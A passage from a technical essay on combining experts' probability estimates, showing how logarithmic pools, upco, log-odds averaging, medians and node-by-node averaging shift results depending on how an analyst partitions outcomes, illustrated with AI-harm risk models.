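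The formula also explains why, in the example of the two bell curves for the cost of an AI incident, more detail raised the pooled probability of a cost above $1 billion from 1.6% to 2.3%. Pooling the full curves amounts to splitting the outcomes very finely on both sides of the threshold. If the cost is above $1 billion, both experts expect it to be fairly close to the threshold, and their affinity is 0.94. If it is below, one expects a cost around $1 million and the other expects a much larger one, and their affinity is 0.65. The odds of a cost above $1 billion therefore rise by a factor of 0.94/0.65, or about 1.46.

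### How much disagreement it takes

Mild disagreement about pathways hardly changes the pooled probability. The table shows two equally weighted experts who both give serious harm a 20% probability but divide it differently between two pathways, with one expert's split the reverse of the other's.

| How each expert divides the harm | Affinity | Pooled probability of harm after splitting |
|---|---|---|
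| 50–50 and 50–50 | 1 | 20% |
| 60–40 and 40–60 | 0.98 | 19.7% |
| 80–20 and 20–80 | 0.80 | 16.7% |
| 90–10 and 10–90 | 0.60 | 13.0% |
| 99–1 and 1–99 | 0.20 | 4.7% |
| 100–0 and 0–100 | 0 | 0% |

Unequal weights make the shift smaller in the running example. If Expert 1 has a weight of 0.9, the affinity is 0.85 and the pooled probability falls only to 17.5%. If Expert 1 has all the weight, the pooled probability doesn't fall.

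Because the formula multiplies odds, the same affinity lowers the probability of a rare harm by a larger proportion than that of a likely one. An affinity of 0.6 takes a harm from 80% to 70.6%, a relative fall of about an eighth. It takes a one-in-a-million risk to about 0.6 in a million, a relative fall of about 40%, because the odds and the probability of a rare harm are nearly equal. An analyst who ignores the partition can therefore make the largest relative errors on the rare catastrophes for which people build risk models.

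The *bayprior* software already reports a number of this kind. It uses the Bhattacharyya coefficient to show how far experts' distributions overlap before pooling, and treats a low value as a sign of disagreement that pooling might hide. But the coefficient for the whole distribution poorly predicts how far the probability of harm shifts. In the running example, the coefficient across misuse, loss of control and no serious harm is 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.80 = 0.92, which looks like close agreement. Most of this comes from the 80% that both experts give to no serious harm, and the rarer the harm, the less its pathways affect the overall coefficient. The harm affinity of 0.6 does predict the drop, but the analyst has to calculate it from the probabilities given harm.

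### Splitting again

Further splitting within an event never raises its affinity. When the analyst divides a cell C into smaller cells, the geometric means of the parts add up to G(C) × a(C), where a(C) is the affinity within C. Since a(C) is at most 1, the event's total cannot increase. By the same reasoning, merging never lowers an affinity. *All you need is log* (Balsubramani, 2026) states more generally that applying the same mapping, even a random one, to the outcomes of several distributions never lowers their affinity.

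Suppose the analyst splits misuse into cyberattacks and biological attacks. Expert 1 assigns 90% of the misuse probability to cyberattacks and 10% to biological attacks, and Expert 2 does the reverse. The geometric means for the two kinds of attack total 3.6%, compared with 6% for misuse before the split, and the harm affinity falls from 0.6 to 0.48. The pooled probability of serious harm is now 10.7%.

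The new split also changes how the pathways compare. Before it, misuse and loss of control each had a pooled probability of 6.5%. Afterwards, misuse has 4.0% and loss of control has 6.7%. Neither expert has changed their mind about either pathway. Loss of control now looks more likely only because the analyst examined misuse in more detail and found more disagreement there. This could mislead someone using the model to decide where to spend a safety budget, even if the total didn't matter to them.

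Repeated splitting can make the pooled probability of serious harm very low, even when both experts keep their own probability at 20%. Suppose the analyst keeps dividing every harmful cell in two, and each time one expert splits the probability 90–10 and the other 10–90. The affinity after k rounds is 0.6 to the power k. The pooled probability falls to 5.1% after three rounds, 1.9% after five, and 0.15% after ten, when there are 1,024 pathways.

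Real experts are unlikely to disagree so sharply at every level, and the fall may level off well above zero. Once the experts agree on the proportions inside every remaining cell, splitting the cells further has no effect. With smooth curves like those for the cost of an incident, cutting the scale into narrower and narrower ranges moves the affinity toward a positive limit, because both curves are almost flat within a narrow range. An analyst can't assume that this limit is close, though, because the next question may reveal a new disagreement.

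### When experts name different pathways

In the extreme case, Expert 1 is sure that any serious harm would come from misuse, and Expert 2 is sure that it would come from loss of control. Both still give serious harm a probability of 20%.

| | Misuse | Loss of control | No serious harm | Any serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 20% | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Expert 2 | 0% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
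| Linear pool | 10% | 10% | 80% | 20% |
| Logarithmic pool, harm left whole | – | – | 80% | 20% |
| Logarithmic pool, harm split by pathway | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The geometric mean of 20% and zero is zero, so both pathways disappear. The pool therefore gives serious harm a probability of zero, although both experts give it 20%. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the mechanism as a veto, because any participant with positive weight can rule out an outcome by giving it probability zero. Here, each expert vetoes one pathway, and together they rule out serious harm, which neither intended. A linear pool has no veto and keeps every value that any of the experts considers plausible, as Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022) note in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*.

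With three or more experts, this can happen even if every pair has a pathway in common, as *Multivariate Fidelities* (2024) points out for affinities in general. Suppose there are three pathways, and each of three experts rules out a different one and gives the other two 10% each. Any two experts share a pathway. But every pathway gets zero probability from one expert, so the affinity is zero, and so is the pooled probability of serious harm.

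Conversely, if the analyst leaves serious harm whole but splits the harmless outcome, and the experts expect entirely different kinds of harmless year, the pool gives every harmless cell zero and serious harm 100%. If no cell gets a positive probability from every expert, the geometric means are all zero and the pool is undefined. This is why Pettigrew and Weisberg require the distributions to overlap in at least one cell.

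Requiring a minimum probability in every cell prevents a pooled zero but makes the answer depend on the minimum. Suppose each expert moves just enough of their 20% to the pathway they had ruled out to meet the minimum. The pooled probability of serious harm is then 9.8% with a minimum of 1%, 3.4% with a minimum of 0.1%, and 1.1% with a minimum of 0.01%. People find it hard to say whether an event they think practically impossible has a probability of one in a thousand or one in ten thousand, yet here that choice changes the pooled probability by a factor of about three.

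### Rules whose weights sum to more than one

Splitting an event makes no difference to its pooled probability when the experts agree on the proportions inside it, but this result depends on the weights summing to one. Some popular rules use weights that sum to more than one.

The simplest is upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". For each cell, the analyst multiplies the experts' probabilities together without taking a root and rescales the results to sum to one. Each expert has a weight of one, so two experts' weights sum to two. If both experts give serious harm a probability of 20%, the products are 0.04 for harm and 0.64 for no harm, and the pooled probability of harm is 0.04/0.68 = 5.9%.

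A result below both experts' figures can make sense if they have independent evidence and each has found reasons to think harm unlikely, because the two sets of reasons together are stronger than either alone. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, give another argument for upco. They consider someone who takes in one source's opinion about one event, adjusts their other beliefs to fit, and then does the same with another source's opinion about another event. Among rules that meet four fairly mild conditions, only upco guarantees the same final beliefs whichever source comes first.

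But splitting an event changes the upco result even when the experts agree on every detail. Suppose both experts divide their 20% probability of harm into two equal pathways of 10%. The product for each pathway is 0.01, so the total for harm is 0.02 instead of 0.04. The pooled probability is 0.02/0.66 = 3.0%.

A thought experiment based on Balsubramani's account of these products shows why. We draw one outcome at random from each expert's distribution and keep the pair only if both land in the same cell. Upco gives the distribution of the outcomes we keep. When serious harm is a single cell, any two harmful draws match. When it is split into two equally likely cells, only half of those pairs match, while harmless pairs match as often as before. With ten equally likely cells, only a tenth of the harmful pairs match.

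| How the analyst divides the outcomes (experts agree throughout) | Pooled probability of harm under upco |
|---|---|
| Harm and no harm both whole | 5.9% |
| Harm in 2 equal cells | 3.0% |
| Harm in 10 equal cells | 0.6% |
| No harm in 10 equal cells | 38.5% |
| No harm in 16 equal cells | 50% |

A logarithmic pool gives 20% in every row. Disagreement among the experts adds to the effect. With the running example's original figures for misuse and loss of control, upco gives serious harm a probability of only 1.1%.

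These numbers depend on an assumption about the experts' starting probabilities. Tammet and colleagues show that upco gives the correct answer to a yes-or-no question if the experts have independent evidence and both started at one-half. If they started at a different shared probability, upco counts that probability twice. With more cells, the rule assumes that the experts started by treating all the cells as equally likely. Splitting harm in two therefore raises their assumed starting probability for harm from one-half to two-thirds. Each expert must then have found stronger evidence against harm to reach 20%, and combining the two sets of evidence gives a lower pooled probability of harm.

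The remedy that Tammet and colleagues describe for yes-or-no questions is to divide out the extra copy of the starting probability. The analyst can do the same for each cell, using a starting distribution that stays consistent when cells are split or merged. If both experts began at 10% for serious harm and now say 20%, the corrected result is 36%. Splitting harm into two equal pathways leaves it at 36%, provided the starting distribution also divides harm equally. The exponents are now one for each of the two experts and minus one for the starting distribution, so they sum to one again. The corrected rule still lacks the marginalization property, and because one exponent is negative, splitting can raise or lower the result. For example, if both experts started from an even division but now assign 90% of the probability of harm to misuse, splitting raises the result from 36% to 48%.

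An extremized logarithmic pool lies between the ordinary logarithmic pool and upco, or beyond them. The analyst raises each cell's weighted geometric mean to a power γ greater than one and then rescales:

P(C) = G(C)^γ / [G(C₁)^γ + … + G(Cₘ)^γ]

With two equally weighted experts, setting γ = 2 gives upco. The usual reason for using such weights is that experts who each have only part of the evidence tend to be too cautious as a group. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) derives a Bayesian justification for them on yes-or-no questions, using normally distributed signals.

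If the experts agree that an event consists of k equally likely cells, splitting it into those cells multiplies its pooled odds by k^(1 − γ). With γ = 1.5, two experts at 20% get a pooled probability of 11.1% for serious harm, which falls to 8.1% when the analyst splits the harm into two equal halves. The shift is smaller than under upco, but it has the same cause. Extremizing makes large cells larger and small cells smaller, and which cells count as large depends on how the analyst divides the events. At 20%, serious harm is the smaller of two cells when the alternative is a single 80% cell. If the analyst divides that alternative into ten cells of 8% each, serious harm becomes the largest of eleven, and pooling raises its probability above 20% instead of lowering it.

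Weights that sum to less than one have the opposite effect, so splitting an agreed harm into equal parts raises its pooled probability. Suppose the two experts each have a weight of one-quarter. The pooled probability of serious harm is 33.3% if the analyst leaves it whole and 41.4% if it is split in half. When the experts agree on all the details, splitting is guaranteed to leave the pooled probability unchanged only if the weights sum to one.

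## Pooling each event on its own

A logarithmic pool needs a complete list of cells, which many analysts never draw up. Instead, they combine the experts' probabilities one node at a time, often using the geometric mean of odds or the median. Work on forecasting platforms often does the same. *Kairosis* (2024) takes 650 questions from the platform Metaculus, with an average of 893 forecasts each, and computes a median within each question. The medians don't have to add up to a fixed total, because the questions cover separate events, such as whether Russia will expand by armed conflict before 2020 and whether China will have a financial crisis in 2017.

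The probabilities of the pathways in a risk model need to add up to the probability of the harm. The geometric mean of odds and the median both have event-wise independence and zero preservation when applied to each event separately. By McConway's theorem, they must therefore produce pooled probabilities that don't add up for some sets of opinions when there are three or more cells. The pooled probability of any one event no longer depends on the partition, but the total for a harm still depends on whether the analyst pools the total or adds up the pathways.

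### Mennen's three outcomes

Alex Mennen (2021), in *Average probabilities, not log odds*, gives an example with three experts and three outcomes, exactly one of which will happen.

| | A | B | C | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| Expert 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| Expert 3 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Geometric mean of odds, event by event | 32.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% | 67.5% |
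| Linear pool | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 66.7% |

The experts' odds for A are 1, 1/3 and 1/3. Their geometric mean is 0.481, which is a probability of 32.5%. B and C get the same figure, so the three outcomes add up to only 97.4%. The odds for "A or B" are 3, 3 and 1, which pool to a probability of 67.5%, but the pooled probabilities of A and B add up to 64.9%.

An analyst who asks only about C would notice nothing wrong, because the pooled probabilities of 32.5% for C and 67.5% for "A or B" add up to 100%. *Log odds are better than probabilities* points out that with two classes, one log odds is always the negative of the other. No such rule holds for three or more classes. Averaging log odds therefore keeps the probabilities of an event and its opposite adding up to 100%, but doesn't guarantee this for three or more classes.

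The gap is small here because the experts' opinions are fairly mild. In the running example of the two AI experts, the pathways total 12.5%, compared with 20% for serious harm as a whole.

With the geometric mean of odds, the parts can never add up to more than the whole. If two exclusive pathways have odds u and v, the odds that one or the other happens are

(u + v + 2uv) / (1 − uv)

The logarithm of this expression is a convex function of log u and log v, so its value at an average of several points is never higher than the average of its values at those points. Pooling the pathways and then combining them gives the value at the average, and pooling the experts' totals gives the average of the values. The pooled total is therefore at least as large as the sum of the pooled pathways.

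If no expert rules out either pathway, and the two pathways together don't cover every case, pooling each event on its own gives the same total before and after a split only when all the experts agree on the probability of each pathway. A logarithmic pool requires them to agree only on the proportions in which the event divides between the pathways. Suppose one expert gives serious harm a probability of 10%, another gives it 40%, and both divide it equally between two pathways. A logarithmic pool gives 21.4% whether or not the analyst splits the harm. Pooling each event on its own also gives 21.4% for the whole, but the pooled probabilities of the pathways add up to 20.6%.

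### Rescaling to 100%

The obvious fix is to divide the pooled probabilities by their total so that they sum to 100%, as one commenter on Mennen's post recommends. In the three-outcome example, this gives each outcome a probability of one third, but so would any fix that treats the outcomes alike, because the example is symmetrical.

In the running example, pooling each event on its own gives 6.3% for each pathway and 80% for no serious harm, which sum to 92.5%. Rescaling these figures to sum to 100% raises the probability of serious harm from 12.5% to 13.6%, close to the 13.0% from a true logarithmic pool.

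The difference comes from scaling twice. A logarithmic pool scales the raw geometric means, which are 6%, 6% and 80%, once. The geometric mean of odds first scales each event against its own opposite. For misuse, the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities is 6% and that of the opposite is 89.6%, so misuse becomes 6/95.6, or 6.3%. The probability of no serious harm stays at 80% because the experts agree about it. Scaling again multiplies every probability by the same factor, so it can't undo these unequal adjustments.

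Rescaled odds also lose the logarithmic pool's main theoretical attraction, which is that updating and pooling give the same result in either order. Suppose Expert 2 instead gives 4% to misuse and 16% to loss of control, and everyone then learns that a serious harm has occurred. If the experts update first, the geometric mean of odds gives misuse 60%. If the analyst pools the three cells, rescales and then updates, misuse gets a slightly lower 59.8%.

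A more serious objection is that an event's pooled probability now depends on which other questions the analyst asks. Mennen replied to the commenters that A would get 32.5% if the experts were asked only about A, and more if they were also asked about B and C. By the convexity argument, the added questions can never lower A's probability, and Mennen argues that such a predictable rise can't be a response to evidence. In the running example, serious harm gets 20% if it is the only question and 13.6% if the analyst asks about the pathways instead.

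When a harm is rare, the sum of the pooled probabilities gives almost no sign of a problem. Suppose two experts each put the probability of serious harm at 10 in 10,000. One assigns 9 of the 10 to the first pathway and 1 to the second, and the other does the reverse. The pooled probability of each pathway is 3 in 10,000, and adding the probability of no serious harm brings the sum to 99.96%. Anyone checking the model would probably attribute the missing 0.04% to rounding. But the total probability of serious harm has fallen by 40%, from 10 to 6 in 10,000, and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 100% restores almost none of that loss.

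### Exclusivity as information to impose afterwards

Defenders of averaging log odds gave Mennen several answers. One thought that the choice of rule was an empirical question, and found the example somewhat contrived because it added structure to a rule that works well for a single event. Another wrote that probabilities have to sum to one only when the events are mutually exclusive and cover every case. This commenter treated the fact that events meet those conditions as background information, so the analyst can average the log odds first and then update the results on that information, plausibly by rescaling.

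This answer fails because the separate results are incompatible even before the update. The probability of "A or B" can't exceed the sum of the probabilities of A and B, whether or not the two events can happen together, because any overlap only makes the union less likely. Yet the pooled figures are 67.5% for the union and 64.9% for the sum, and in the running example they are 20% and 12.5%. No background information could make these figures consistent, so the analyst has no coherent starting point for the update. The commenter partly concedes this, noting that the usual updating methods need a full distribution to start from, not just three averages.

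The experts already took exclusivity into account, which is why each one's figures sum to 100%. Mennen points out that an arithmetic mean satisfies any linear constraint that all the experts satisfy, so a linear pool of their figures also sums to 100% without adjustment.

If the analyst pools each event on its own anyway, exclusivity determines what the pooled probabilities must add up to, but not how to adjust them to reach that total. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew, 2017) compares two repairs, each of which moves to the nearest consistent set of probabilities under a different measure of distance. Using a generalized form of relative entropy rescales the probabilities, while using squared distance adds the same amount to every cell. Pettigrew's general formulas also imply a third repair, which adds the same amount to every cell's log odds so that the probabilities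 sum to one. This repair matches the averaging of log odds more naturally than the other two.

| Treatment of the event-by-event figures | Misuse | Loss of control | No serious harm | Any serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply every probability by the same number | 6.8% | 6.8% | 86.4% | 13.6% |
| Add the same amount to every log odds | 8.0% | 8.0% | 83.9% | 16.1% |
| Add the same amount to every probability | 8.8% | 8.8% | 82.5% | 17.5% |

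For the rare harm, the three repairs give estimates of 6.0, 7.7 and 8.7 in 10,000. All three distribute the same missing 0.04%, but the highest estimate is about 45% above the lowest.

Pettigrew cites a theorem that supports making some repair. By any measure in a wide family of distance measures, including all three used here, the nearest consistent probabilities are closer to the truth than the inconsistent ones were, whichever cell contains the truth. But the nearest consistent probabilities depend on the measure, so the theorem doesn't show which repair is best. Some repairs also have obvious defects. If the list in the running example had a fourth cell that both experts considered impossible, adding equal amounts would give it 1.9%.

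Rescaling fails if the analyst has also pooled the total, because multiplying 6.3%, 6.3% and 20% by the same number will never make the first two add up to the third. Pettigrew finds the same difficulty in an example where two epidemiologists give probabilities for a flu pandemic in 2019, in 2020, in neither year, and in one year or the other. No simple extension of rescaling works for all four. The analyst can still look for the consistent probabilities with the smallest average relative entropy from the experts', but the answer then depends on which events are included. The probability of a pandemic in one of the two years is about 74% if the calculation uses only the three cells and about 73% if it also includes the union. In the AI example, the same calculation gives serious harm a probability of 13.0% from the three cells and 15.9% if serious harm as a whole is also included. Linear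 pooling combined with squared distance avoids this problem, and Pettigrew treats this as a reason to prefer it.

Jaime Sevilla's *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* (2021) defends the averaging in a different way. In the three-outcome example, Sevilla gets 33.33% for A by pooling over the full list and 32.47% by pooling over only A and not-A. Sevilla attributes the difference to shortening an expert's odds of 1:2:1 to 1:3 before pooling, which discards information. In the comments, Mennen traces the gap to the experts' different beliefs about how likely the other outcomes are if A doesn't happen, and Sevilla agrees.

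The shift formula confirms these figures. Given that A doesn't happen, Expert 1 divides the probability equally between B and C, while the other two divide it two to one, one favoring B and the other C. The affinity of these opinions is 0.961. Dividing the pooled odds of 0.481 by this number gives 0.5, which is a probability of one-third. So the two-cell calculation lacks the experts' opinions about B and C, not exclusivity, since A and not-A are already exclusive.

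Sevilla's argument may justify using the logarithmic pool, but not for an analyst who pools every node as a separate yes-or-no question. That analyst merges everything outside each event into a single alternative, which Sevilla considers a mistake.

### Medians

Taking the median of each node separately causes the same kind of inconsistency, and the discrepancy can be larger. In Mennen's example, the median is 25% for each of the three outcomes, so the medians sum to only 75%. The median for "A or B" is 75%, although the medians for A and B sum to 50%.

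The next example has three experts and the two familiar pathways.

| | Misuse | Loss of control | Any serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 5% | 15% | 20% |
| Expert 2 | 10% | 2% | 12% |
| Expert 3 | 15% | 1% | 16% |
| Median | 10% | 2% | 16% |
| Average | 10% | 6% | 16% |

The median for serious harm is 16%, but the medians for its two pathways add up to 12%. The median for no serious harm is 84%, so the three medians sum to 96%. Rescaling them to sum to 100% raises the probability of serious harm only to 12.5%.

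This weakens the democratic argument for the median. A majority of the experts, the first and second, think the probability of misuse is at most 10%. A different majority, the second and third, think the probability of loss of control is at most 2%. Only the second expert, who belongs to both majorities, thinks the total is as low as 12%.

Unlike with the geometric mean of odds, adding up the medians for each pathway can also give a higher figure than the median of the experts' totals. If three experts give the two pathways (10%, 10%), (10%, 1%) and (1%, 10%), each pathway has a median of 10%, and the medians add up to 20%. The experts' own totals are 20%, 11% and 11%, with a median of 11%. An analyst who adds up medians therefore can't assume that the result is too low or too high.

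The medians for each pathway add up to the median total when the experts rank in the same order on every pathway. If the experts who give higher probabilities for misuse also give higher ones for loss of control, the same expert is in the middle on both, and that expert's total is the median total. Statisticians call quantities that rise together like this comonotonic. *Value-at-Risk, Tail Value-at-Risk and upper tail transform* (2025) notes that any quantile of a sum of comonotonic quantities, including the median, equals the sum of their separate quantiles, however many there are.

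The experts don't have to agree on the proportions for the median to stay the same. If three experts give the two events figures of (2%, 1%), (10%, 2%) and (30%, 20%), the medians for the two events add up to 12%, which is also the median of the experts' totals, although the experts divide the harm quite differently. With these figures, a logarithmic pool would shift if the two events were merged.

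*Partial comonotonicity and distortion riskmetrics* (2025) studies weaker conditions under which quantiles add up. With an odd number of experts, the medians add up if one expert gives the median figure on every pathway and each of the others stays on the same side of the median. For example, five experts might give (1%, 3%), (2%, 1%), (5%, 5%), (8%, 9%) and (9%, 7%) for two pathways. The two lowest experts swap order between the pathways, and so do the two highest, but the medians still add up to the median total of 10%.

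A panel will come close to this pattern if its members differ mainly in how pessimistic they are in general, but not if some worry about misuse and others about loss of control.

Researchers can also pool whole distributions by taking the median of each parameter. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine learning researchers, fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's forecast of when a development would happen. It then took the median of the curves' shape parameters and the median of their scale parameters. The pooled curve rose more steeply than the one produced by an earlier survey's method, which averaged respondents' probabilities for each year.

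The resulting curve is a proper distribution, so its probabilities for different periods always add up. But the result depends on which two numbers the team uses to describe each curve. Suppose three respondents' gamma curves have shapes of 1, 2 and 3 and scales of 10, 30 and 20 years. The mean of a gamma curve is its shape multiplied by its scale, so the respondents' mean waiting times are 10, 60 and 60 years. The median shape is 2 and the median scale is 20 years, so the pooled mean is 40 years. If the team had described the same curves by shape and mean, the pooled mean would have been 60 years.

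### Trimmed means

A trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest. With three experts, dropping one answer from each end leaves only the median. With more experts, the trimmed mean is a compromise between the median and the ordinary average. It too can change when an event is split.

| | Misuse | Loss of control | Any serious harm | Sum of the two pathways |
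|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 5% | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| Expert 2 | 10% | 2% | 12% | 12% |
| Expert 3 | 15% | 1% | 16% | 16% |
| Expert 4 | 8% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| Expert 5 | 12% | 3% | 15% | 15% |
| Average | 10% | 5.2% | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| Trimmed mean, one dropped at each end | 10% | 3.3% | 14.7% | 13.3% |
| Median | 10% | 3% | 15% | 13% |

For both pathways, the trimmed mean drops Experts 1 and 3, who gave the highest and lowest figures. For serious harm as a whole, it drops Experts 1 and 2, because Expert 3's high figure for misuse and low figure for loss of control combine into a middling total. The trimmed mean for serious harm therefore averages a different set of experts than the trimmed means for the two pathways.

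The analyst could instead drop whole experts and average the remaining experts' figures for every event. The pathways would then add up to the total, but the analyst would still have to decide which event to use when picking out the extreme experts. Dropping the experts with the highest and lowest totals gives a 14.7% probability of serious harm, while dropping those with the highest and lowest figures for misuse gives 13.3%.

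## Sequential steps, overlapping pathways and time periods: when averages shift too

Plain averaging, or a linear pool, avoids the shifts that affect medians, trimmed means and geometric means when the numbers being averaged are probabilities of exclusive cells. It then gives the same answer at every level of detail. But many nodes in a risk model hold other kinds of number, such as the chance that one step of an attack succeeds if the previous step did, or the risk of an accident in a single year, and the model multiplies these together. Averaging the experts' numbers at each node and then multiplying the averages generally gives a different total from calculating each expert's total and averaging those.

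### Steps in sequence

Suppose an attack does harm only if someone attempts it and succeeds. Expert 1 thinks attackers will probably try and fail. Expert 2 thinks they probably won't try, but would have a good chance of succeeding if they did.

| | Attempt | Success, given an attempt | Successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| Average | 50% | 35% | 10% |
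| Product of the two averaged nodes | – | – | 17.5% |

The experts' totals average 10%. Multiplying the averaged nodes gives 17.5%, which is higher than either expert's figure.

The guarantee for linear pooling doesn't apply to the second column, because "success, given an attempt" is not a cell of a partition. The cells are no attempt, a failed attempt and a successful attack. Expert 1 gives them 20%, 72% and 8%, and Expert 2 gives them 80%, 8% and 12%, so the linear pool is 50%, 40% and 10%. In this pool, the probability of success given an attempt is 10/50, or 20%, whereas averaging the experts' conditional probabilities gives 35%.

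The 20% is also an average of the experts' 10% and 60%, but Expert 1 has 80% of the weight because he or she thought an attempt four times as likely as Expert 2 did. The 35% is their equally weighted average, even though it applies only if an attempt takes place, which Expert 1 expected and Expert 2 did not.

The gap depends on whether the same experts give high figures at both nodes. The average of the products equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which is positive if experts who are high on one node tend to be high on the other, and negative if they tend to be low. Here the covariance is −7.5 percentage points. If the experts swapped their figures for success, the node averages would still multiply to 17.5%, but the experts' totals would be 48% and 2%, which average 25%. An analyst with only the node averages can't tell whether 17.5% is too high or too low.

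The error can be very large even when the experts agree on the overall probability. Suppose Expert 1 is certain that someone will attempt the attack and gives an attempt a 1% chance of success, while Expert 2 gives a 1% chance of an attempt and is certain that it would succeed. Both put the probability of a successful attack at 1%. Averaging their estimates at each node gives 50.5% for an attempt and 50.5% for its success, and multiplying these averages gives 25.5%.

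Averaging the experts' probabilities at each node does no harm if they disagree about only one of the nodes that the model multiplies. If they disagree about two or more, the result depends on how finely the analyst has divided the sequence. Suppose one expert gives an attack a 36% chance of success and another gives it 1%, and each thinks its steps are equally hard. If the analyst splits the attack into two steps, the first expert gives each step 60% and the second gives each 10%. The average for each step is 35%, so the attack's estimated chance of success is 35% × 35%, or about 12%.

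| Number of steps | Result of averaging each step and multiplying |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18.5% |
| 2 | 12.3% |
| 4 | 8.8% |
| 14 | 6.7% |
| No limit | 6.0% |

The fourth row is plausible, since the catalog that SaferAI uses for its cyber models has 14 tactics. The limit of 6% is the geometric mean of 36% and 1%. An analyst who averages the experts' probabilities at each node of a long sequence can therefore end up close to a geometric mean of their totals without choosing to use one.

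The order of the questions also matters. Pennock and Wellman take two experts and two events, A and B. The first expert gives A 20%, and gives B 40% if A happens and 60% if it doesn't. The second gives A 80%, and gives B 80% if A happens and 30% if it doesn't. Their answers average 50% for A and 60% for B given A, so the probability that both events happen is 30%. If the analyst instead asks about B first and then about A given B, averaging the answers gives 33.3%, even though the experts' beliefs are the same. The experts' own probabilities that both events happen are 8% and 64%, which average 36%.

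Pennock and Wellman prove that this problem extends beyond averages. An event's node holds its unconditional probability if the event comes first in the order, and its probability given all the other events if it comes last. A rule that pools one node at a time and gives the same result for every order must therefore have the marginalization property, and must also give the same result whether the analyst pools or updates first. The only such rule that keeps any opinion all the experts share is a dictatorship.

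Researchers have nevertheless proposed pooling node by node. *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models* (2018) describes a two-stage method for combining experts' causal models. The analyst first merges their diagrams into one, then pools the matching conditional probabilities. Pennock and Wellman's proof concerns the kind of pooling done in the second stage.

The analyst can instead average whole models. Pennock and Wellman point out that one way is to keep each expert's model separate, work out the answer within each one, and average only the answers. If the analyst needs a single combined model, they have to calculate its conditional probabilities by dividing one pooled probability by another, as with the 10/50 above. Maynard-Reid and Chajewska (2013) build combined models this way in *Aggregating Learned Probabilistic Beliefs*. They tested the method on a 37-node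 model for monitoring intensive care patients, with two simulated experts who had each learned from part of the data. The combined model came fairly close to one learned from all the data.

### Overlapping pathways

The two AI experts' pathways have been exclusive so far. Suppose instead that misuse and loss of control can each cause a serious harm in the same year, and that each expert considers them independent, so that one happening doesn't change the probability of the other. The probability of at least one serious harm is then

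1 − (1 − probability of misuse) × (1 − probability of loss of control)

Expert 1 gives the two pathways probabilities of 18% and 2%, which makes the total 1 − 0.82 × 0.98, or 19.64%. Expert 2 reverses the two figures and reaches the same total. Averaging the two experts' figures for each pathway gives 10% for each, which makes the total 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%.

The difference comes from the overlap. Each expert gives a 0.36% probability to both harms happening, but averaging the nodes first gives 1%, which lowers the total. If one expert gave both pathways 18% and the other gave both 2%, their totals would be 32.8% and 4.0%, with an average of 18.4%. The averaged nodes would still give 19%, which is too high. When some experts are generally more pessimistic than others, averaging the nodes therefore gives a result that is too low for sequential steps and too high for overlapping pathways.

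These gaps are small because there are only two pathways and both are unlikely. If there were 20 independent pathways, and one expert gave each a probability of 18% while the other gave each 2%, averaging the experts' totals would give 66%. Averaging their probabilities for each pathway first, and then combining those averages, would give 88%.

Averaging whole models may not preserve a belief that all the experts hold. Both AI experts consider the pathways independent. In the pool, each pathway has a probability of 10%, but the probability of both is 0.36%, not the 1% that independence would require. The pathways are dependent in the pool because news of a misuse incident would support Expert 1's view, and Expert 1 thinks loss of control is unlikely.

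Whether a pool should preserve independence that the experts agree on depends on why they believe in it. Maynard-Reid and Chajewska give an example with two experts who have each seen six cases. Two features of the cases are exactly independent within each set of six but not in the twelve cases together, and the linear pool matches the frequencies in all twelve. The experts' agreement on independence was an accident of small samples, so preserving it would have been a mistake. An analyst might reasonably want to preserve it if the experts had a causal reason to think the pathways were unconnected.

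### Time periods

A risk that lasts several years is a set of overlapping pathways, one for each year, and an expert who thinks the risk is high in one year will usually think it is high in the others. Suppose one expert puts the annual risk that an institution will fail at 10%, another puts it at 0.1%, and both expect it to stay constant.

| | 1 year | 10 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 10% | 65.1% | 99.997% |
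| Expert 2 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| Average of the experts' totals | 5.05% | 33.1% | 54.8% |
| Average annual risk, compounded | 5.05% | 40.4% | 99.4% |
| Geometric mean of odds of the experts' totals | 1.0% | 12.1% | 98.4% |
| Geometric mean of odds of the annual risks, compounded | 1.0% | 10.0% | 65.0% |

Averaging the experts' ten-year risks gives about 33%, while averaging their annual risks and compounding over ten years gives about 40%. When the experts expect different constant risks, compounding the average always gives the higher figure. Over a century, the compounded average leaves almost no chance of survival, although one of the two experts thinks survival very likely. With the geometric mean of odds, compounding gives the lower figure here, and the difference is small over ten years but very large over a hundred.

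The analyst can remove the gap for the linear pool by treating the year of first failure as a partition. Its cells are failure in year 1, first failure in year 2, and so on, with a last cell for no failure within the period. The cells are exclusive because an institution can fail for the first time only once. Expert 1 gives first failure a probability of 10% in year 1 and 9% in year 2, and Expert 2 gives it 0.1% and just under 0.1%. The averages are 5.05% and 4.55%, and the averages for all ten years add up to the same 33.1% as before.

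The pooled annual risk is then no longer constant, although both experts think the annual risk is constant. If the institution survives the first year, the pooled risk for the second is 4.55/94.95, or 4.8%. If it keeps surviving, the pooled risk falls to 2.9% by the tenth year and 0.15% by the fifty-first. Each safe year is evidence for the expert who expected safety, so that expert's weight in the pooled annual risk grows. Expert 1's weight falls from 50% to 28% after nine safe years. *The LR1 Lifetime Distribution* (2026) gives the general formula for lifetimes that follow a mixture of two distributions. The risk at any age is an average of the two distributions' risks, weighted by the probability of surviving to that age under each distribution. These weights change with age even though the original mixture is fixed.

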